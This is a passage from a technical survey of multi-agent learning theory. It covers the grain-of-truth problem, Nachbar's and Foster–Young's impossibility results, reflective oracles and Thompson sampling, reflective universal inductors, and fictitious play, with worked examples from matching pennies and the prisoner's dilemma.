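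Suppose an agent is sure that its opponent's policy is in this class. Once either of them defects, the opponent will defect in every later round, so the agent should do the same. Its only decision is when to defect first if the opponent hasn't. Each choice, including never, gives a policy in the class, so the best response is in the class whatever the agent's prior over the class.

Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each round counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. The best response to π_10, which first defects in round 11, is π_9, which first defects in round 10. An agent unsure whether it faces π_10 or π_∞ should choose π_9 if it gives π_10 a probability above 0.28, and π_∞ otherwise. Two agents whose priors cover the whole class both have a grain of truth, so the theorem applies, and they either cooperate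 forever or both defect from some round on.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever has a total discounted value of 7.5, and no policy in the enlarged class does better. But an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 7.8. An agent that is nearly certain of facing tit-for-tat should therefore choose a policy outside the class.

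Adding the alternating policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to tit-for-tat and 0.1 to π_∞, which never forgives. It should start to alternate, but switch to permanent defection if the opponent doesn't return to cooperation in round 3, and the class doesn't contain that policy either. Leike and colleagues consider this problem typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts.

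### Why rich classes fail

A prior over every possible policy would contain the best responses, but no agent using it could learn to predict every opponent. For any forecasting rule in matching pennies, some opponent shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of at most one half, and tails otherwise. Against that opponent, the rule never gives the side shown a probability above one half. A useful prior therefore has to concentrate on a smaller class of policies.

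The 1996 version of Nachbar's paper on learning in repeated games uses a very small game to show what can go wrong. Two people repeatedly play matching pennies, and each believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. Each could learn to predict any of these three policies. However, the best response to these beliefs is to treat the opponent's first move as a sign of what will follow. The matcher copies that move in every later round and the mismatcher shows the opposite side, so neither follows a policy that the other considered possible.

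Suppose both players show heads in the first round. From then on the matcher shows heads, the mismatcher shows tails, and the matcher loses every round. The matcher has seen one head followed only by tails, which a fair coin can produce but the other two policies cannot. Even after a thousand tails, the matcher is certain that heads and tails are equally likely in the next round, so it sees no reason to stop showing heads.

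Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem is general. In many infinitely repeated games, players who optimise given sufficiently diverse beliefs will each choose a policy that the opponent was certain they would not choose. Nachbar (2003, published 2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, reformulated the result for pairs of policy sets, one for each player. Whatever the players believe, the sets cannot have all three of the following properties.

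- **Learnability.** If both players follow policies from the sets, each player's forecasts become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Consistency.** Each player's own set contains policies that are as close as one likes to a best response to that player's beliefs.
- **Diversity.** The sets contain simple variations on their members. For example, if one player's set contains a deterministic policy, the other's contains policies that run the same procedure but relabel its output.

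This holds for sufficiently impatient players if neither has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. It holds however patient the players are if both can guarantee more by randomising than by playing any fixed action. In matching pennies, for example, a fixed action guarantees 0, while a coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5.

The proof pairs each deterministic policy s for the matcher with an "evil twin", a policy for the mismatcher that predicts s's next move and shows the other side. Against the twin, s earns 0 in every round. If the matcher's prior allows for the twin and the matcher can learn to predict it, a matcher following s would come to expect a payoff of 0 and would switch to another policy, so s is not a best response to that prior.

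The twin is hardly more complicated than s, because it needs only one extra instruction to swap heads and tails. Any limit on complexity that allows s, such as remembering only the last ten rounds or running on a computer, will normally allow the twin too. If the players can learn to predict every policy within the limit, no deterministic policy within the limit is a best response. Randomised policies don't help, because a randomised policy is a best response only if the deterministic policies it mixes are best responses too. Allowing more complicated policies makes the best response more complicated still.

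The prisoner's dilemma falls outside the theorem because defecting is always better in a single round. The class of policies π_t isn't diverse either, since it contains no policy that defects first and cooperates later. Nachbar concludes that players can learn to predict each other in games like matching pennies only if something like an equilibrium assumption is already built into what they consider possible.

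He also concedes that his strongest version of diversity is arguably too demanding, because it ignores payoffs. A careful player might reasonably exclude some simple variations that no sensible opponent would choose. Norman (2022) makes a related objection in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, arguing that players need only be able to learn optimal play for play to converge to equilibrium. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where both players gain from being predictable, unlike in matching pennies, where each tries to avoid it.

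### Rational players who cannot predict

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2012, first version 2001), Foster and Young assume nothing about the players' priors and do not even require them to use Bayes's rule. They start from a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and require every equilibrium to give positive probability to all actions. Before play begins, they add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. The players know the distribution, but each learns only their own payoffs. The players then repeat the resulting game forever, optimise perfectly, and use any rule they like to forecast each other's actions from past ones.

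If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all draws of them, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of the player's forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes.

The reason is simplest when players care only about the current round. In matching pennies, two players who forecast accurately can't both make definite choices, because the one about to lose would foresee it and switch. So at least one player must randomise, but a rational player randomises only when indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose the matcher's randomly drawn payoffs are 1.02 for matching on heads, 0.99 for matching on tails and 0 for failing to match. The matcher is indifferent only if the forecast probability that the opponent plays heads is exactly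 0.99/2.01, or about 0.4925.

After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, so a forecasting rule can produce only finitely many forecasts. Payoffs are drawn at random from a continuum, so the probability that any of these forecasts leaves a player exactly indifferent between actions is zero. The players therefore almost never randomise, though accurate forecasting would require it. Patient players could in principle use more elaborate policies, but Foster and Young show that good forecasts would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again has probability zero.

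This result does not conflict with Kalai and Lehrer's, because in these games almost every draw of the payoffs leads at least one player to a policy incompatible with the other's prior. For example, if each player models the other as a coin of unknown bias, each expects the other to randomise but, given that forecast, chooses heads or tails with certainty, which is a policy the other has ruled out.

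When both players use fictitious play in matching pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium proportions, even though the players' individual choices are usually not random. An outside observer who looks only at these frequencies might therefore not notice that the players still fail to predict each other's next move.

### Best responses that no program can compute

These problems remain even when the prior covers all computer programs. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each one positive probability, and an agent with that prior can learn to predict any opponent that is a program. But by the evil-twin argument, a best response to such a prior in repeated matching pennies is not a program. If two agents with this prior both best-respond in that game, each plays a strategy outside the other's prior.

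In 1987, the economist Ken Binmore raised a version of this difficulty for a single round of play. He treated each player as a decision procedure that takes a description of the opponent's procedure as input and outputs an action. As Nachbar notes, no procedure plays matching pennies optimally against every opposing procedure, because some opponent will always use the procedure's description to choose the action that makes it lose.

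In 1996, Nachbar and William Zame showed that in many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some programs have no computable best response. An agent could know such an opponent's code in full and still be unable to compute how best to play against it.

As a simplified example, suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 in every round, and neither choice carries an immediate penalty. In round n, the opponent starts running the nth program on a list of all programs. If that program ever prints 0 or 1, the opponent rewards the agent for having chosen the same number. A best response must match every program that prints either number. But if a computer could carry out this best response, some program on the list would calculate the agent's choice for its own round and print the other number. The agent would miss that reward, so its policy would not be a best response.

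Therefore, no class of ordinary programs contains its own best responses in all such games. Leike and colleagues construct such a class by giving programs access to a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use it.

### What finite levels leave out

An agent at level l assigns zero probability to opponents at its own level or above, so two agents at the same level lack a grain of truth about each other. Raising both by one level adds their old policies to their priors, but it also gives them new policies that the priors exclude. Nachbar describes a similar mismatch between two players who each expect the other to toss a coin of fixed bias, and so each assume the other is less sophisticated.

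The mismatch matters only if the levels behave differently. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects, so a level-3 agent correctly predicts another level-3 agent. In the guessing game, a level-2 player is certain that the others will name 33.3. If they all name 22.2, which the player gave a prior probability of zero, Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero. Agents in an interactive POMDP can often avoid this because their observations are noisy. In the tiger game, an agent whose models all predict that the other will listen can attribute a creak to mishearing. It can still update its beliefs, but it may keep explaining away evidence that the other agent reasons more deeply.

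In *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) extended Kalai and Lehrer's result to agents of this kind, who plan over an infinite horizon and see only part of what happens. The agents' initial beliefs must satisfy *truth compatibility*, which in essence means that no agent rules out a sequence of observations that the agents' real policies could produce. If every agent meets this condition, their behaviour reaches an approximate subjective equilibrium in finite time and an exact one in the limit. In a *subjective equilibrium*, each agent best responds to beliefs that agree with everything it observes, although it may be wrong about things it never sees.

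The difficulty in Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's title is finding initial beliefs that are both natural and compatible with the truth. This difficulty made convergence hard to demonstrate by computation, and they count that against using equilibrium as the solution concept for such problems. Spreading belief over the lower levels is natural, but it leaves out an opponent at the agent's own level. A designer who knew the opponent's real policy could add it to the agent's prior. But that might change the agent's best response, and the agent's new policy could then fall outside the opponent's prior.

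## Reflective oracles: predictions that remain true when agents use them

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code will never produce an output. A device that predicts every program correctly also seems impossible, because a program could look up the prediction of its own output and then do the opposite.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape both problems by relaxing the demand for correct predictions at a single point. Their device answers queries about probabilistic programs, which can toss coins and can also query the device while they run. Each query names a program T and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The device is a *reflective oracle* if its answers obey three rules:

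- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1, meaning yes.
- If T outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0, meaning no.
- If the probability is exactly p, either answer is acceptable, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

When the oracle randomises its answer to a query, it uses the same probabilities every time, and each answer is independent of the others.

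### The program that does the opposite

Let L be a program that queries the oracle about L itself, with p = 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

If 1 − x is above one half, the first rule requires x = 1, but then L never outputs 1. If 1 − x is below one half, the second rule requires x = 0, but then L always outputs 1. So 1 − x must equal 1/2, which means the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. The third rule permits this because L's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold.

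The one half comes from the threshold in the query. If L used p = 0.7 instead, the same argument would give 1 − x = 0.7, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3 and L would output 1 with probability 0.7.

Let C be a program that makes the same kind of query about itself and outputs the answer unchanged. An oracle that always answers 1 is right about C, because C then always outputs 1. An oracle that always answers 0 is also right, as is one that answers by tossing a fair coin. The rules fix the oracle's answer about L but allow these three possibilities for C. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle exists, and programs like C show that there are many.

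### From answers to equilibrium

L resembles matching pennies, in which any definite prediction of the players' moves becomes false once they act on it, and only random choice is stable. The resemblance becomes exact when agents use the oracle to choose their actions.

Suppose an agent can take action 1 or action 0, and that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that works out the payoff u(1) of the first action and u(0) of the second, then outputs 1 with probability

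(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half when action 1 is better and below one half when action 0 is better. For example, if action 1 is worth 0.7 and action 0 is worth 0.4, E outputs 1 with probability 0.65. The agent submits the query (E, 1/2) and takes whichever action the oracle returns. The agent never runs E, so E's code can refer to other agents whose code refers back to this agent.

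In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let m and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. The matcher's expected utility is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so the matcher's program E outputs 1 with probability q. The mismatcher's expected utility is 1 − m for heads and m for tails, so the mismatcher's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − m. If q were above one half, the oracle would make the matcher show heads, so m would be 1 and the mismatcher's program would never output 1. The oracle would then make the mismatcher show tails, so q would be 0, which is a contradiction. A q below one half fails in the same way, and so does any m other than one half. The only consistent oracle therefore picks heads or tails for each player with equal probability.

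The thresholds in these queries are always one half, but the oracle can randomize its answers with other probabilities. If a match on tails is worth only 0.5 to the matcher, the matcher is indifferent when q = 0.5(1 − q), so the oracle's answers must make the mismatcher show heads with probability 1/3, which is the mismatcher's mixed strategy in the game's equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that whenever agents of this kind meet, the oracle's answers to their queries obey the three rules if and only if the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The theorem requires no list of players, because each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of a world that a program can describe. Agents with more than two actions compare them in pairs, keeping the better one each time.

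Mixed strategies are a little puzzling because an indifferent player has no reason to randomise in the right proportions. An agent with a reflective oracle asks it which action is better. If neither is, the oracle sets the proportions instead of the agent, randomising its answer so that everyone else stays indifferent too.

### A Bayesian agent inside its own prior

These agents play one round and know the code of everything around them. To solve the grain-of-truth problem, Leike and colleagues extended the method to agents that act over many steps and begin with only a prior.

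A reflective oracle has to handle programs that may run forever. Take a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. When asked whether the probability of a 1 is above a given threshold, the oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but either answer is allowed in between. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. An agent can find the resulting probability by binary search, starting with the threshold 1/2 and then moving to 1/4 or 3/4. Ten queries locate it to within about 0.001. The search uses the program's code without running it, so it works even for programs that never stop.

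The class consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, after the oracle has filled in any missing probability. Some of these environments contain other agents. An agent's prior gives each environment ν a positive weight w(ν), for example a larger weight to environments with shorter programs. After a history h, the agent's forecast of its next observation e if it takes action a is the *Bayesian mixture*

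ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over the whole class and w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν.

Leike and colleagues show that ξ belongs to the class by describing a program that generates it. The program goes through the list of environments, uses the oracle to find each one's probabilities, and adds up the weighted terms. The posterior weights depend on the probability ξ gave to the history so far, which is shorter than the history the program is extending. Each step therefore relies only on earlier ones, so the calculation isn't circular and the mixture is on the list. This argument fails for ordinary programs because some of them never stop, and no program can determine which.

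When a mixture belongs to its own class, the class also contains an opponent that reads the mixture's forecast and does the opposite. In matching pennies, this opponent asks the oracle whether the mixture gives heads a probability above one half, and shows tails if the answer is yes. Because the opponent is in the class, the mixture's forecasts must approach the opponent's actual behaviour. The opponent is certain to show tails when the forecast is above one half and heads when it is below, so after some round every forecast must be exactly one half. From then on the oracle can randomise its answers, and the opponent's moves become coin tosses, which the mixture predicts as well as any predictor could.

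### Choosing the best action with one query

An agent with a forecast still has to plan. With the oracle, it can calculate each action's value as precisely as it wants by looking far enough ahead, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the steps after the 44th together carry less than 1 percent of the total weight.

Close approximations aren't enough to choose an action, however, because an agent that refines its estimates until one action is clearly ahead will never stop if two actions are worth exactly the same. As in the one-round game, Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V(α) and V(β) are the optimal values of actions α and β. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half, then takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. When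 the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal.

The resulting policy is a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of policies that the agents' priors cover, which solves the grain-of-truth problem.

The policy usually has to be random. Every environment also has an optimal deterministic policy, but a program with the oracle typically cannot carry it out, because the program would have to break ties deterministically and cannot recognise a tie.

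If the agents know the game and one another's policies, the same method gives a stronger result. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so their policies depend on one another. Leike and colleagues show that this circular definition has a solution, in which each agent's program contains the code of all the others and uses the oracle to choose its best action after any history. Because the oracle's answers are correct for every history, including those that never occur in play, the policies form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which each player would also respond optimally after every possible departure from it. Such an equilibrium, unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, cannot rest on a threat that a player would not want to carry out.

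### Finding an oracle by trial and error

The original proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to compute one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that finds one, though only in the limit.

They list all possible queries. At stage k, the search has a *partial oracle*, which gives a provisional answer to each of the first k queries. Each provisional answer is a probability of answering 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k), so each stage has only finitely many possible partial oracles. The search then works as follows.

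1. It runs every program named in the first k queries for k steps, using the provisional answers whenever a program queries the oracle. It allows for rounding error and counts only the outputs that are certain to remain when the answers become more precise.
2. If a program already outputs 1 with probability above its threshold, the provisional answer to that query has to be 1. If it already outputs 0 with probability above one minus the threshold, the answer has to be 0. A partial oracle that breaks either rule fails.
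3. If the partial oracle passes, the search moves to stage k + 1, where it adds one more query and may adjust each earlier answer by at most 2^(−k−1).
4. If every possible extension fails, the search backtracks and tries a different partial oracle at an earlier stage.

The program L shows how an early choice can go wrong. Suppose the query about L comes first on the list and L takes ten steps to finish. L produces no output during the first nine stages, so any provisional answer passes. From stage 10 on, only an answer of exactly one half can pass. If the search started with the answer 0, the permitted adjustments can have raised it to at most 511/1024 by stage 10. L then still outputs 1 with probability above one half, so the answer fails, and the search has to return to the first stage and try another.

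The search never runs out of candidates, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a partial oracle that passes at every stage. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search can return to any stage only finitely often. Its choices eventually settle, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore *limit computable*, and so are the policies that use it.

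A reflective oracle also cannot decide whether programs halt. If it could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself in finite time, instead of querying for it, and then reliably do the opposite. The randomness in the oracle's answers hides the information a program would need to do this.

### When a grain of truth is not enough

So far the agents have known which game they are playing. An agent that also has to learn the game may act badly forever, even if its prior includes the true environment. Leike and colleagues show this with *dogmatic priors*, which give very high probability to environments where deviating from one particular policy means getting a reward of 0 from then on. As long as the agent does reasonably well by following that policy, it never tries anything else.

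In their example, two agents with such priors play matching pennies repeatedly, without knowing the rules or even that there is an opponent. The matcher's prior makes it repeat the sequence ααβ, where α and β are the two sides of the coin. The mismatcher's prior makes it play α every time. The matcher wins two rounds out of three and earns 2/3 on average, while the mismatcher earns 1/3. Either agent could win every round against the other's sequence, the matcher by always playing α and the mismatcher by repeating ββα. Neither ever does, so they never come close to an equilibrium.

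A simplified version of the mismatcher's beliefs shows why experience doesn't help. Suppose the mismatcher gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that if it departs from α, it will earn 0 in every later round, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it will win every later round. Departing has an expected reward of 0.1 per round, less than the 1/3 it already earns. Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as it keeps playing α, so Bayes's rule leaves their probabilities unchanged.

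The problem goes away if the players know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bayesian players with suitable priors over all the policies in the class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for approaching equilibrium in any repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often. Leike and colleagues claimed this kind of convergence in 2016, but they did not construct the policy class it requires, and they thought every agent also had to know that the others were Bayesian. The 2025 paper, which shares two of the 2016 paper's three authors, constructs the class and shows that the extra knowledge is unnecessary.

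### Thompson sampling

For unknown games, both papers replace the Bayes-optimal policy with *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment, then updates its beliefs on everything it has seen and draws again. It keeps each draw until the remaining discount weight falls below a small fraction of its value at the start of that draw. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1 percent, a draw lasts 44 steps. The fraction shrinks over time, so later draws last longer.

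Thompson sampling breaks the deadlock because the agent sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. With the beliefs above, the mismatcher would draw the harmless hypothesis about one time in ten. It would then depart from α and win a round. That win is impossible under the other hypothesis, so the mismatcher would rule that hypothesis out.

If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the class, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's policy at time t is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 as t grows. When every agent's policy is within ε of its best response, the policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The result covers every computable game with finitely many players, actions and observations, including games that never repeat. The agents don't need to know how many others there are.

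This guarantee gives no rate of convergence and does not identify which equilibrium the agents approach. The equilibrium is generally not subgame-perfect, because agents cannot learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. If an experiment leads to a reward of 0 forever, an agent that has tried it counts as optimal afterwards, since no policy could do better from there. An agent using Thompson sampling therefore tries experiments that the dogmatic agent would avoid, including some that the dogmatic agent might have been right to avoid.

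The prior needs more care than in the Bayesian case because an agent has to be able to sample from its posterior. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require weights that add up to 1 and that the agent can calculate to any chosen precision. The best-known simplicity prior, due to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, gives a weight of 2^(−n) to a program whose shortest description has n bits. It doesn't qualify because its weights add up to less than 1, so an attempt to sample from it might never finish.

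### How the construction avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar's theorem seemed to rule out such a class, because it has learnability, consistency and diversity, the three properties he proved incompatible. Wyeth and colleagues explain that his proof works only if the class also contains, for each random policy, a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.

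The reflective-oracle class violates this condition because it contains a policy that, in round t, asks the oracle which action the tth program on the list of all programs is more likely to choose, and does the opposite. If that program is deterministic, the policy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every deterministic program is on the list, so none of them can be the policy's counterpart. The evil twin therefore does no damage, since it defeats deterministic policies and the best responses in this class randomise.

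Foster and Young's result relies on random payoff disturbances that rule out exact indifference. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result by considering only games that a program can generate. There are countably many of these, so arbitrary real-numbered disturbances never arise. They add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value, because its treatment of programs that do not halt affects the exact values in the mixture. This answers the formal objection, but Foster and Young's theorem still holds for players whose payoffs contain such disturbances.

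### How long an approximation takes

Limit computability gives no time bound. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision", since a user can stop the search at any time and read the current answers but cannot tell how close they are. In the example of L, the first nine stages did not reveal that the initial answer was wrong. Another program might need a billion steps to reveal the error, and no general method can predict the number of steps.

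Leike and colleagues reply that the search at least allows approximations, which suggests that practical methods could follow from it. This is a fair point, since most idealised Bayesian agents are harder to approximate. But an agent that runs the search for a fixed time and acts on the result is an ordinary program. An opponent with slightly more time could run the same search and exploit the agent, so the convergence theorems no longer apply.

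Exact answers are available for a limited set of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries whose programs query the oracle only about one another, each at most B times. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, in which any Nash equilibrium yields correct oracle answers. The answers are the first n players' probabilities of choosing action 1. Another nB players copy those probabilities so that a program can draw several independent answers to the same query, and the last nB play variants of matching pennies against the copies to keep them accurate. Two programs need six players if each makes one call, and 42 if each makes ten. An algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can then calculate the oracle, but in such cases the oracle only restates an equilibrium problem and is no easier to compute.

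### Sharing an oracle

The results also require all the agents to consult the same oracle. In a one-round game, the shared oracle determines which equilibrium they play. In the corridor where R2G agents could fail to coordinate, both agents keeping left, both keeping right, and each tossing a fair coin are all equilibria. One reflective oracle leads both agents left and another leads both right. If each agent uses its own oracle, one may keep left while the other keeps right, each having confidently but wrongly predicted that the other would choose the same side. The theory explains how agents can predict each other correctly, but they agree on one set of predictions only because the theory assumes they share an oracle.

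The objection is weaker in repeated play. Agents can hold different priors while sharing an oracle, so their beliefs and experience also affect the outcome. They can learn to predict an opponent who uses no oracle, because the class contains every computable policy, whichever oracle defines it. But a policy that relies on one oracle may fall outside the class defined by another, so agents with different oracles may lack a grain of truth about each other. Oracles can differ greatly. According to Wyeth and colleagues, for any probability distribution over sequences of moves, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable, because an oracle can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt.

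Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they tentatively suggest that it might hold for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend for one agent predicting its own future choices, since the agent can use the same oracle to model itself and its surroundings. They apply the idea to Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that forecasts its own behaviour instead of planning far ahead, and show that the oracle supplies a class of policies that includes the agent's own.

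Nachbar thought that players in games like matching pennies need an equilibrium-like assumption. The shared oracle serves as that assumption, although it is far more general than expecting a particular equilibrium in a particular game.

### Reflective universal inductors

In a more recent construction, the oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a *reflective universal inductor*, ρ, as a weighted average of the predictions of all programs of a certain kind, which can query an oracle about ρ. A program gives the oracle a history h, a possible next bit b, and a threshold p, and the oracle reports whether ρ gives b a probability greater than p after h. As before, the oracle must answer correctly except when that probability is exactly p. ρ is a fixed point because the average depends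 on the programs, the programs depend on the oracle, and the oracle depends on the average. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a ρ exists for each suitable prior but leave open whether it is unique.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any program with access to the oracle | The shared forecast ρ |
| Probability that a program never halts | Divided between the possible outputs | Left out of the forecast |
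| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Queries per output | Unlimited | A program must fix a maximum in advance |
| Planning | Exact, over an infinite horizon | Approximate, over a finite horizon |

The second row gives the reason for the change. For the earlier program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, a reflective oracle reports a probability of 1 somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, but the program doesn't determine the exact number. The inductor counts only the 0.3 and the 0.5, which removes this arbitrariness. But the new construction needs a stronger sharing assumption, because every agent must now have the same prior as well as the same oracle.

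The limit on queries rules out exact optimal planning, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate a small error. Their forecasts still become accurate, because a world that contains such agents is also in the class. Their play approaches a type of equilibrium if the number of steps grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, but it may not if the number of steps stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues use a dogmatic prior to construct an environment in which an agent with a fixed planning horizon never settles on the policy that is best by its own standards, even though its prior includes the true environment.

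Most of the agents in this report predict only what is outside them. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also predict their own actions, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it. If an agent believes that another works in a similar way, its own choice becomes evidence about the other's. Suppose the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects. Let c be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3c and defecting 5 − 4c, so an agent that reasons this way cooperates whenever c is above 5/7, which includes the case of two identical copies.

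Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would defect, because they judge each action by what it would cause, and one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The agents predict each other correctly in both cases, so the disagreement is about how an agent should use its predictions. Meulemans and colleagues define a new family of *embedded equilibria*, in which each policy is a best response once the agent takes such similarities into account. They show that agents can reach a version of this equilibrium with either type of oracle, so the cooperative result does not depend on the new inductor.

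They also compare the inductor to a neural network trained on records of interacting agents, such as the transformers behind current language models. Such a network produces a forecast directly, without simulating agents that simulate each other. When its forecasts are imperfect, it may help to reason explicitly through k levels of "I think that you think". This adds no information about the other agents, but the extra computation brings the forecast closer to the ideal Bayesian one. The extra levels would be redundant for an agent with a perfect inductor.

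This is an appealing explanation of why finite levels might help an agent that is aiming at a fixed point, but it is an analogy, not a theorem. The convergence results apply to exact Bayesian averages with access to an oracle that no computer can fully provide. A trained network learns from agents that are not yet acting on its forecasts. Once they do, their behaviour may change in ways that make the forecasts wrong.

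## Predicting behaviour without modelling the reasoning behind it

The other player's reasoning affects a best response only through the probabilities of that player's actions. Levels, nested beliefs and oracles are all ways to calculate those probabilities, so an agent that can estimate them from data can leave the reasoning out. In the two-agent tiger game, agent i tracked a distribution over j's beliefs and concluded that j would open a door about three times in four. Someone who had watched a thousand such games could get that figure by counting, without assuming anything about how j regards i. The same applies over many rounds, when j's next move may depend on what i has done. A full description of j's policy includes that dependence, so i could plan optimally from the policy alone.

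The hard part is learning the policy from a limited record. Albrecht and Stone review the main methods and their weaknesses.

| Method | How it works | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Fits a chosen kind of model to the observed actions | May need many observations, and much time and memory |
| Type-based reasoning | Assigns probabilities to several ready-made policies | Predicts badly if no policy on the list is close to the real one, and the probabilities don't reveal this |
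| Classification | Uses earlier data to place the agent in a category, such as "aggressive" | Needs a lot of data and is hard to update during play |
| Implicit modelling | Builds the other agent's behaviour into the agent's own values or strategies | Hard to inspect or to reuse with a different planner |

Policy reconstruction includes fictitious play and many richer models. All of these would count as subintentional in the interactive POMDP framework. One method treats the opponent as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few internal states, and searches for the smallest automaton consistent with the observed moves. Another stores past situations and predicts from what the opponent did in similar ones.

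### Best responses to observed frequencies

Suppose both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, best responding to the frequencies of each other's past moves, and show heads whenever those frequencies are tied. The matcher shows heads for 3 rounds, tails for 7 and heads for 11, while the mismatcher shows heads for 1, tails for 5 and heads for 9. The matcher therefore wins one round, loses two, wins three, loses four, and so on. The runs keep getting longer, but each makes up a smaller share of the record, so both players' frequencies of heads approach one half.

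Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists other games in which they do, including those where all players have the same interests. But the frequencies do not converge in every game. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) cites the classic counterexample, Lloyd Shapley's non-zero-sum two-player game with three actions.

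Even in zero-sum games, the frequencies may approach the set of equilibria without converging to one of them. Suppose the mismatcher has a third option that gives the matcher 0.25 whatever the matcher shows. In equilibrium the mismatcher always takes it, and the matcher may show heads with any probability from 0.25 to 0.75. Moon's theorem implies that if the players start without prior beliefs, the matcher's frequency of heads never converges, however the players break ties.

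Convergence can also be very slow. The usual measure of the remaining distance is the *duality gap*, the total that the two players could gain by best responding to each other's frequencies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the gap is at most proportional to 1/√t. Wang refuted this in 2025 with a counterexample in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/k). For k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. In both constructions, the players always have a single best response after a prescribed first move, so the slow convergence doesn't depend on how ties are broken.

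### Critics that see every action

Counting suits games with a few actions, but a robot rarely faces exactly the same situation twice. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduces MADDPG, an algorithm that uses neural networks instead. Each agent has an *actor*, a policy that turns its own observations into actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the agent's future reward from the observations and actions of all the agents. MADDPG beat PR2 in the competitive Particle World tasks.

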